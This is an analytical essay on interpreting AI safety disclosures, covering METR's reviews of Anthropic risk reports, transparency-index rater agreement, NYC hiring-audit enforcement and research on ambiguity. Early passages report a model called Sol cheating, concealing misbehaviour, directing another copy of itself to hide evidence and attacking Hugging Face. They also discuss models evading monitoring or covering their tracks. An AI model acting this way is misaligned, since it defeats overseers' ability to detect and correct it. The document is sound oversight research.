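Like OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, one of Anthropic's internal research suites could rule out an ability but not confirm it. The suite's designer judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not be equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, which means only that Anthropic could no longer use this suite to rule out that equivalence.

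Bad news can also be reassuring when it shows that monitoring is sensitive enough to detect problems. METR's own observations and incidents OpenAI shared showed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR took this as an encouraging sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, reasoning that monitoring that detects these faults would also detect more worrying ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

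The argument is sound but limited. A monitoring system that never finds anything gives little evidence that it can detect problems, but catching a model that cheats fairly openly is weaker evidence that the system would catch one that hides its intentions well. METR recognised part of this weakness, since the incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Sol was also one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face the following month, so its cheating may have been a warning about the model as well as a good sign about the monitoring.

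### A missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given improvements to scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk from automated research as very low.

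METR reviewed earlier Anthropic reports on sabotage in October 2025 and March 2026. It then examined this one using Anthropic's non-public supplement, which included the survey questions and details of the follow-up. In the original version of its review, published in May, METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as negative.

According to the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with the five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR summarised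 the result more accurately, saying that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up.

One missing answer out of 16 would not change the result much. The lowest option matters more, because it covered 0 to 50 per cent. If all 15 respondents had thought the chance was 40 per cent, Anthropic could have reported the same result, although hardly anyone would call a 40 per cent chance "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

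Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Even without any pressure, this biases the result toward lower risk. If two people overstate the risk because they misread the question and two understate it for the same reason, following up with only the first two corrects their answers and leaves the other two wrong. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, and it called the follow-up a minor issue.

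The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. Staff could see from the title and opening that it concerned whether the model had reached ASL-4, Anthropic's next safety level, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because software developers' estimates in its experiments had been poorly calibrated.

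Two of METR's objections concerned the argument around the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, reasoning that a model would automate it before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. It also objected that a model could be dangerous without replacing researchers completely. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction, progress might still accelerate dramatically, and a survey about replacing a whole employee could miss that.

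In the end, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model substantially automating a risky field. This absence is also a "no evidence" result, but a fairly informative one, because many people were using the model and some would probably have noticed and publicised such a large change. This evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it cannot show that Anthropic's conclusion was well supported at the time. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards but that its system for making such decisions had broken down.

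A hurried reader could also wrongly conclude from METR's review that Anthropic's evidence was adequate apart from some flaws, because METR labelled its objections "minor" or "significant" and none of them "critical". These labels show how much each flaw affected METR's final view, and they understate how weak the report's own evidence was. METR reserved "critical" for problems severe enough to make it disagree with the conclusion, and it already had outside reasons to agree. Without those reasons, METR wrote, it would have asked for much more information and might have classified some issues as critical.

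Anthropic received a list of METR's disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. METR then updated its review, expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements but the report had left out. With those two issues removed, METR rated the presentation of the evidence as sufficient but still objected to the reasoning. METR rightly recommends the original version, because someone who read only the updated one might not notice that Anthropic had first presented the survey inaccurately.

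Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it requested no redactions. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, a change on 29 April lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request external reviews of risk reports. The trust had not requested one for the August report, as thezvi noted.

### Missing details in published results

METR found the missing survey answer because Anthropic gave it non-public information. Most readers have only the published scores, which often lack the details needed to begin drawing a conclusion. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often these details are missing. They combined results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other contributors into one database of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

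They looked for a minimal set of settings needed to rerun each test. For ordinary benchmarks, the set includes the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, which act over many steps, it also includes the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

| What Reuel and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacking at least one of these settings | 96.5% |
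| Combinations lacking the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent tests lacking the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark reported by only one party | 98.2% |

Developers disclosed fewer of the basic evaluation settings than independent evaluators did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' entries included none of these settings, while the independent evaluators' entries included 16.6 per cent of them on average.

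These figures describe the database, so they may overstate how much developers withhold. A company could report the temperature in a long PDF, and the setting would still be missing if the database had taken only the score from a leaderboard. This leaves a reader with much the same difficulty as an undisclosed setting, since she has to notice the gap and look for the PDF. But these counts aren't enough to accuse a company of withholding a setting.

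The study's figures on conflicting scores are also easy to misread. Reuel and colleagues flagged cases where results from different parties differed by more than 5 per cent. They flagged 7.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, but 94 of the 181 groups of results (51.9 per cent) in which several organisations had reported the same metric. The higher figure applies only to those groups, not to AI scores in general. The flag also ignores sampling variation, so on a small benchmark two careful teams' results could differ by more than 5 per cent by chance.

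The researchers interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and people working on policy between February and April 2026 to decide what readers needed. There were 12 interviewees from nine organisations according to the main text, but 10 interviewees according to the abstract. The technical evaluators mostly wanted to know whether they could reproduce a score. All the policy participants asked who had reported the score, and they wanted clear conclusions because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details.

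The resulting website displays the same records in two ways. The research display shows which settings are missing and how much scores diverge when, for example, the temperature differs. The summary display, which is the default and is meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, instead uses sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also briefly describes what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

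The website should help with gaps that readers don't notice, because it marks missing details that an ordinary table would leave out. But simplifying also has risks. The summary display can reduce the explanation of a score to "Higher scores rank higher", which might mislead a regulator looking at a test of dangerous knowledge, where a higher score is worse. Readers might also assume that the single "main caveat" is the only one. Participants liked the design, and one called the time it saved "huge", but Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested systematically whether people who use it interpret results more accurately.

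### How readers treat silence

Under a theory that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in 1981, a reader who notices a gap should assume the worst. Suppose five companies have measured the danger of their models as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, and each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all of them stayed silent, a reader would assume the average, 30. The companies at 10 and 20 would then publish to show they were safer. The average of the silent companies would rise to 40, so the company at 30 would publish too. The average would become 45, and the company at 40 would follow. Only the company at 50 would have no reason to publish, so a reader could infer that a silent company had scored 50.

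The argument that silence implies bad results assumes that the reader knows each company has a score, that publishing has no drawbacks and that companies cannot lie. AI companies often have other reasons for silence. They may never have run the test, or the details might help an attacker or a competitor. A reader should therefore ask how often a company with good results would also stay silent.

Suppose 30 per cent of companies have a worrying result and 70 per cent of those stay silent. If only 10 per cent of companies with good results stay silent, silence raises the probability of a worrying result from 30 to 75 per cent. If 60 per cent of companies with good results stay silent, perhaps for security reasons, the probability rises only to 33 per cent. This is why a missing temperature setting is very weak evidence about any one developer when almost 94 per cent of results lack it. A developer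 that omits a test that all its competitors report deserves more suspicion.

People seem less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had pairs of participants play a simple laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number and could report it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders mostly reported high numbers and withheld low ones. Receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, so senders earned more by withholding low numbers. Senders had also predicted fairly well how receivers would react, which suggests they took advantage of receivers deliberately.

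Receivers who repeatedly learned the true number after guessing became more sceptical of silence, while those without repeated feedback remained too trusting. The participants were not regulators, and the game did not involve AI. A professional reader should be more alert to a company's motives, but she may get even less feedback than the receivers did, because if a company leaves out a test result and nothing goes wrong, she will probably never find out what the result was.

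Requiring disclosure doesn't solve the problem if the discloser can make the information hard to use. In the experiments in *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report the truth but could choose how complicated to make it, for example by giving receivers a long string of numbers to add up. Senders often chose complexity, and they profited because receivers made systematic mistakes. The results suggested that receivers either did not see why a sender would complicate a report or were overconfident about their ability to work it out. A system card can have the same effect, even unintentionally, if the one result that matters is in an appendix after a hundred pages of other tests.

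A discloser can hide part of the truth by being vague. *Spin doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could describe what they knew truthfully but imprecisely. In theory, a sceptical receiver should assume the least favourable value that the description allows, because a sender with something better would have been more precise. In the experiment, senders used vagueness to their advantage, and some receivers interpreted it too generously. The statement "Performance remained below expert level" gives an AI developer similar freedom, because it is true of a model that scores just below the experts and of one that scores zero.

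Documents for freely downloadable models contain many statements of this kind. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that 498 had a model card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields. The safety sections often relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing how the model had been tested or under what conditions it became less safe. That warning is true of nearly every language model, so a reader can't use it to tell a dangerous model from a fairly safe one.

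Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation. If users punished silence as the theory predicts, one might expect the most popular models to have the fullest documentation. The finding is weak evidence, because the study compared only models that were already popular, and a model card can contain many safety terms with little detail about any of them. Still, it gives no sign that user demand is leading developers to explain their safety tests.

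Regulators could create some of the missing feedback themselves. Before asking a company for a result it left out, an official can write down what she expects, then compare her guess with the answer. Illinois's auditors could do the same with redactions, since they will see the full documents. If an official's guesses are consistently too favourable, she is too trusting when companies omit information. If they are consistently too harsh, the companies probably have better reasons for the omissions than she thought.

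## How far readers of the same disclosure disagree

Several teams have had two people separately judge the same company documents and counted how often they disagreed. The largest count comes from an academic project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The widest gap was between a city agency and state auditors in New York, who reviewed documents from the same companies. None of these readers was deciding whether an advanced model is dangerous, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much regulators would disagree over a safety report.

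### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement, the share of judgements on which two readers give the same answer, can be high even when neither has read carefully. Suppose two reviewers are checking 100 system cards for a detail that few companies report. Without reading the cards, each marks five at random "yes" and the rest "no". They will agree on about 90 cards, because 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

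Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The lazy reviewers would have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. A kappa of 0.5 means that the readers' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. If two readers each answer "yes" to a share *q* of yes-or-no questions, the share on which they would agree by chance is *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

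### Scoring the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. It uses 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, and awards a point for each one the developer's disclosures satisfy. Two researchers score every indicator independently, then discuss their disagreements and settle on a score.

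*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported 148 disagreements in 1,000 judgements about 10 developers for the 2023 edition. In 2024 there were 206 disagreements in 1,400 judgements about 14 developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported 138 in 1,300 judgements about 13 developers.

Calculating kappa requires knowing how often each researcher awarded a point before they talked. The table uses the average final score as a rough substitute, on the assumption that both researchers awarded points equally often.

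| Edition | Agreement | Average final score | Chance agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85.2% | 37 | 53.4% | 0.68 |
| 2024 | 85.3% | 58 | 51.3% | 0.70 |
| 2025 | 89.4% | 41 | 51.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa for 2023 is (0.852 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) = 0.68. The final scores are imperfect substitutes for the first ones because companies could contest those, but the difference has little effect on the estimates. If the researchers had awarded points 30 per cent of the time in 2023 instead of 37, kappa would be 0.65. In 2025 the average score rose by 9.71 points after companies responded, so it must have started at about 31. Using that figure lowers kappa from 0.78 to 0.75.

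Easy cases have a larger effect on measured agreement. In 2023, none of the ten developers earned a point on 18 of the 100 indicators, which accounts for 180 of the 1,000 judgements. If the researchers agreed on all 180, their 148 disagreements fell among the other 820, which gives a disagreement rate of 18 per cent and a kappa of about 0.64 for that group. Kappa adjusts for how often readers answer "no", but it doesn't account for how obvious some of those answers are.

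Agreement rose by only a tenth of a percentage point between 2023 and 2024, which is surprising given how the team changed its method. In 2023 it searched for public information, which often bore only indirectly on an indicator. In 2024 it asked each developer for a report that addressed the indicators one by one, partly to make scoring less subjective. The direct answers may have helped but also created more borderline cases, since it is easier to agree about a company that has published nothing than about one that has published a partial answer. The group of developers had also changed.

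Agreement was higher in 2025, after the team had rewritten most of the indicators. For one indicator, the old standard required only "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", while the new one required a list of the capabilities the developer specifically optimised in the later stages of training. Two readers should be more likely to apply the new standard in the same way. But only nine indicators stayed the same, and companies also disclosed less than in 2024, so we can't tell from the figures how much the more specific wording helped.

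All of these judgements are about whether a company disclosed something, which is easier to decide than what the disclosure means. One of the 2025 indicators is whether the developer discloses its risk thresholds. Two researchers could agree that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework discloses them and still disagree about whether its High threshold for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment. A yes-or-no score also cannot show the kind of spread that appeared when auditors put numbers on words such as "remote". Officials interpreting a safety commitment would therefore probably agree less often than the index's 85 to 89 per cent.

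### What changed when the companies replied

In every edition, the team sent companies their initial scores and let them object. The 2023 round lasted two weeks. In 2024 the exchange took several weeks of emails and video meetings. Bommasani and colleagues write that companies used it to clarify what they had already written and to disclose new information.

These replies can raise a score for different reasons. Suppose researchers deny a company a point for hardware because it wrote only that it trained its model "on our standard cluster". If the company points to a page of its report that describes the cluster, the researchers missed or misunderstood something. If it reveals the number of chips for the first time, the researchers read the original text correctly and the company has improved its disclosure. Only the first kind of correction is evidence that the company and the researchers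 read the same text differently. The same distinction applies to METR's exchanges with Anthropic over its staff survey.

The index's averages do not measure clarification separately. In 2024 developers disclosed information that had not been public on an average of 16.6 indicators, but that figure covers both their initial reports and their replies. The eight developers that the index had also scored in 2023 gained 19 points on average, and Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the overall improvement to new disclosures. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of their points. In 2025 companies "clarified, corrected, or otherwise updated" their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Their scores rose by about half that number of points, so many of the updates evidently earned no points.

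Some replies both gave new information and clarified why a company had been silent. In 2024, several companies explained that they did not use human labour to create training data. Without that explanation, a reader who found nothing about wages or working conditions could easily have assumed that the company was hiding them.

The 2025 replies also allow a rough estimate of how often two readers agree on a wrong judgement. Suppose each researcher misjudged a share *e* of the indicators, independently of the other. They would disagree whenever exactly one of them was wrong, so 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.106, and *e* is about 5.6 per cent. Both would be wrong on only 0.3 per cent of the judgements, or about four out of 1,300.

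Yet the response round added about 126 points across the 13 companies. If the researchers had settled their 138 disagreements no more accurately than a coin toss, and every mistake had lowered a company's score by a point, that would explain 69 of the added points. The four shared mistakes would bring the total to 73. A few of the other 50 or so points came from the team applying its standards more consistently, but most must have come from new information or from misreadings that both researchers shared. The totals don't show how many were shared misreadings, and the rate of disagreement would not have revealed any of them.

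The team could separate the causes by recording, for each changed score, whether the sentence that earned the point was already in the company's disclosure when the researchers first read it.

In 2025, seven of the 23 developers the team contacted submitted reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The researchers compiled reports for six developers that had not submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI, and sent those companies their scores too. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it spent less time explaining itself.

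For those six companies, the team also tested how thoroughly it had searched by giving an AI agent the same permitted sources and comparing the results. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check its work. Not all of the missed information would have changed a score, but the researchers missed something slightly more often than two of them disagreed about a score. Two reviewers may therefore reach different conclusions about a company because they read different material.

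### One problem or seventeen in New York City

The most striking disagreement between public bodies is hard to interpret because they put in different amounts of effort. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. These employers must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

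The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors then reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller published these findings in December 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

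These figures don't give a single agreement rate, because the 17 problems may not have been at 17 different companies. Suppose the city's one case was among the companies with problems. If each problem was at a different company, the two bodies agreed on 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa is about 0.06. If all 17 were at five companies, they agreed on 28 of 32, or 88 per cent. That rate is similar to the transparency index's, but kappa would be only 0.30, because a reviewer who clears nearly every company will agree with most other reviewers about the companies that have no problems.

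The state auditors attributed the inadequate reviews mainly to the department's failure to follow procedure. They found that it had not used its formal Enforcement Workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when it decided whether companies had broken the law. An official who never checks whether an auditor was independent has failed to apply the independence requirement, rather than interpreted it differently from her colleague.

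Different readings could still account for some of the gap. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI advises employers on such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concern the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methodology, and public posting. Anyone can check whether a summary is on a company's website, but the law requires companies to post it in a "clear and conspicuous" manner, and two officials may disagree about whether a link at the bottom of a privacy policy qualifies. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found that employers had interpreted the posting rule in different ways and sometimes ignored it.

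Neither DLA Piper nor Timko and Schmidt says how many of the 17 cases came from different readings and how many from different effort, so any percentage would be a guess. The department could find out by reviewing the same 32 companies again with its workbook and the technology office's help. Any remaining disagreement with the state auditors would much more likely come from how each side reads the law.

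The state auditors' procedures were more thorough, which is a good reason to trust their count over the city's. But they called the violations "potential", and nobody has established how many were real. That seems unlikely to happen soon. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate the potential violations fully and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

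Even reviewers who work equally hard can draw different conclusions from these audits because demographic data is missing. The law requires an auditor to report each group's impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of the group divided by the rate for the most selected group. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.84. Suppose it also selects 10 of 40 applicants whose sex the employer did not record. The ratio would fall to 0.74 if all 40 were women and rise to 0.98 if all were men. One reviewer could reasonably call the tool acceptable and another could call it suspect, even if they agree on everything in the report. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 bias audits and concluded that the tools' ratios could often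 fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing demographic data.

An employer that publishes nothing is even harder to judge. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so one with no bias audit on its website may be breaking the law or may have no duty to publish. The public cannot tell which, a situation that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance." Two reviewers who disagree about such a company can't settle the matter by reading its website more closely.

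### Different standards for safety frameworks

Published ratings of AI safety frameworks also disagree, but much of that disagreement comes from what the raters chose to measure. In December 2025 SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent.

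Stelling and colleagues on the SaferAI team put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the explicit commitments in each framework, while other ratings include evidence such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the SaferAI team gave discretionary language less credit than a firm promise. Another reviewer could understand that phrase the same way and still give it more credit because she thinks companies need room to adapt. The two reviewers would disagree about what a good framework contains, so asking Google DeepMind what it meant would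 not settle the disagreement.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators applying their standard might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a criterion, particularly when the language is ambiguous or fits the criterion awkwardly. They also say that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) is not always sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25 to 50 would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would be enough to close the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind, so their relative ranking isn't very meaningful. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is much too large to explain this way.

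The team's procedure doesn't show how often such decisions arose. One researcher first scored three of the four areas, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team repeated the process until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but reviewers who start from someone else's score are likely to be influenced by it, so their eventual agreement is weak evidence of how clear the frameworks were. To estimate that, at least two people would have to score the same passages independently, as the transparency index's researchers did.

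The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so outsiders who disagree with a score can see whether the team understood the passage differently or wanted more from it. They can also check the score for the AI company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, as the team disclosed. Someone who worked on a document may know better than other readers what an unclear sentence was meant to say, and so may not notice that it is unclear.

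### Ratings of security controls

Agreement was lower in a small test of how strong assessors judged safeguards to be. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors independently rate 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. Both assessors used the same fixed version of each project, the same scoring guide and the same list of files that could count as evidence. They scored each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong).

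The two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases, or 60 per cent. Agreement expected by chance was 32 per cent, so kappa was 0.41. Their scores were within one level of each other in 29 cases, or 96.7 per cent. This slightly overstates their agreement, because a four-level scale leaves limited room for scores to be far apart. Two assessors scoring at random, but using each level as often as these two did, would be within one level of each other about 68 per cent of the time.

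A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a difference of one level on this scale counts as two-thirds of an agreement, and kappa rises to 0.58. With quadratic weights, it counts as eight-ninths, and kappa is 0.73. Agreement across the same 30 pairs of scores can look mediocre or fairly good depending on how much a one-level difference counts, so a reader who sees only "kappa = 0.73" needs to know which weights were used.

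Huang and colleagues found that assessors disagreed mostly where a project described a practice in its documentation but had no separate file or setting to inspect. For example, a project might say that it scans its code for vulnerabilities but have no automatic check that blocks unsafe code. One assessor may give credit for the description while the other looks for the check. Vulnerability scanning produced the only two-level difference, with scores of 0 and 2 for KServe. The assessors agreed in both projects about whether the developers had specified exact versions of the outside software they used, which a reader can see in a particular file.

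The pattern has exceptions. The assessors also agreed in both projects about performance monitoring, although the permitted evidence for it was ordinary documentation. And with only 30 ratings by two people, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent if the ratings were independent. But the explanation makes sense, and it would apply to much of a system card. When a company writes that it "monitors internal use for signs of misalignment", a reader without access to the monitoring system can judge the claim only from the description.

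When the evidence was still ambiguous after the two assessors re-examined it together, they kept the lower score. This rule gives a definite score without establishing what the project's developers meant. A project that scans its code but documents the scanning badly will get a lower score than it deserves.

The disagreements seem likely to affect the final risk ratings more than Huang and colleagues expect. The researchers think a large effect is unlikely because nearly all the disagreements were only one level apart. But in 7 of the 12, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not, so they differed over whether there was any acceptable evidence of the control. The framework gives an attack its highest feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores 0. Changing the score of a control on which a core defence depends from 0 to 1 can therefore be enough to move the attack out of the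 highest category, whereas a change from 2 to 3 may make little difference to the rating.

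## Asking the discloser what was meant

A regulator can ask a company what it meant, but she will do so only if she notices that a sentence has another possible meaning. The company will clarify without being asked only if it realizes that readers might misunderstand. Psychology experiments suggest that both sides often miss the ambiguity, although none of the participants were reading AI disclosures.

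### Overconfidence about being understood

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, had people say ambiguous sentences aloud and try to convey one meaning to a listener. With a sentence such as "the guard watched the man with binoculars", a speaker would have to make clear who was holding the binoculars. Speakers overestimated how often they had succeeded. Someone with one meaning in mind apparently hears it in her own words and forgets that the listener may not.

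In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Kruger, Epley and colleagues found a similar problem in writing. People who sent sarcastic and serious messages expected recipients to tell them apart about as well by e-mail as by voice. Recipients did considerably worse by e-mail, and they were overconfident too. People who write system cards have a further handicap, because they know the details of their tests and may not notice when a sentence makes sense only to someone who knows those details.

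The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the combined problem in his 2007 essay *Double Illusion of Transparency*. The writer thinks the explanation was clear and the reader thinks she understood it, so neither has a reason to check. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project may be an example, since the clause had been public for about ten months before OpenAI noted that others might read it differently.

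An official could instead try to imagine what the company's staff were thinking. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this approach in *Perspective Mistaking*, a long series of experiments on how accurately people judge one another's thoughts, feelings and preferences. People became more accurate when they could ask the other person, but not when they were told to take that person's perspective. The people answering had little reason to mislead, but a company under investigation may have a strong one. A regulator should therefore expect to learn more by asking than by imagining, but must also decide how far to believe the answer.

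### How METR questioned Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic argued in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included the passages it planned to redact. METR and Anthropic could discuss the draft in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of its internal review and let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

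METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's test results would be particularly misleading, beyond the well-known limits of such tests. Another was that METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so they could check what their employer had told outsiders.

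A checklist like this is a good remedy for the double illusion. A reader who has misunderstood a sentence usually doesn't know which one, so she can't ask about it. But she can list her assumptions, and the company can correct any that are wrong. The method still depends on wording, since two people could disagree about what counts as "particularly misleading". Anthropic's answers are also not public.

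After reading the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview provides only weak reassurance. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, it had a 20 per cent chance of reaching one of them, compared with 67 per cent for five independent interviews.

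METR also asked for more detail on five topics, and Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly in calls. One topic was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning that could make it less useful for monitoring. Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The checklist answer was clear and METR had understood it, but it was probably wrong.

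Anthropic saw METR's initial review, with its disagreements and recommendations, and both the review and the report went through several revisions. METR's published review, dated 28 October, assessed the version of the report METR had received two days earlier. Anthropic checked the review before publication, as their nondisclosure agreement required, and made no changes.

### What "complex" covered

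One of METR's objections concerned the word "complex". Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks. Anthropic gave two examples, sabotaging an experiment and launching an unauthorised copy of a model, but did not specify how complex a task had to be.

The word "complex" is ambiguous because it can mean long or difficult. Copying figures between spreadsheets for three hours is long but simple, while a five-minute judgement may be difficult. A reader who takes "complex" to mean long will think the claim covers the spreadsheet work but not the judgement, and a reader who takes it to mean difficult will think the opposite. The word is also vague, since neither length nor difficulty has an obvious cut-off.

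METR suggested that Anthropic could define the claim by task length. This would settle which kind of complexity Anthropic meant, and a figure such as "tasks that take a person more than an hour" would also set a boundary. An outsider could then look for a counterexample. METR thought the imprecision mattered because it did not believe the claim held for simple reasoning and suspected that Anthropic had drawn overconfident conclusions from the claim elsewhere in the report.

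METR classed the wording as a minor issue, and the published review still listed it. Two months of questions and revisions had therefore not clarified the adjective's meaning, at least in the public text.

### Why the fall in objections is hard to interpret

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. The drop from 23 issues to 12 does not necessarily mean that discussion resolved 11 of METR's objections.

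METR points out in a footnote that the two lists are not directly comparable because some issues in the published review were new. If 4 of the final 12 were new, for example, 15 of the original 23 were no longer listed. METR also notes that Anthropic dealt with some issues in conversation or other written messages.

As with the transparency index's rebuttals, an objection can disappear even if nobody misread anything. Anthropic might have rewritten a passage or supplied new evidence, or METR might have decided that its objection was mistaken. The changed answer about training pressure probably removed or altered some objections, but it did so by correcting the report.

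The issues also differ in importance. A company could remove ten trivial objections by adding footnotes and leave the one that matters. METR's division of issues into minor and significant helps with this, but the drop in significant issues from 6 to 3 also happened for an unknown mixture of reasons.

### One report, two reviews

METR kept better records the next time. It published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the draft it received on 11 February 2026 and one of a revised draft from 3 March. In between, METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points and sent the company a draft of the first review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. The table compares this process with the earlier one.

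| | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft reached METR | 20 August | 11 February |
| Final draft reached METR | 26 October | 3 March |
| Questions | Checklist and five follow-up topics | More than two dozen points |
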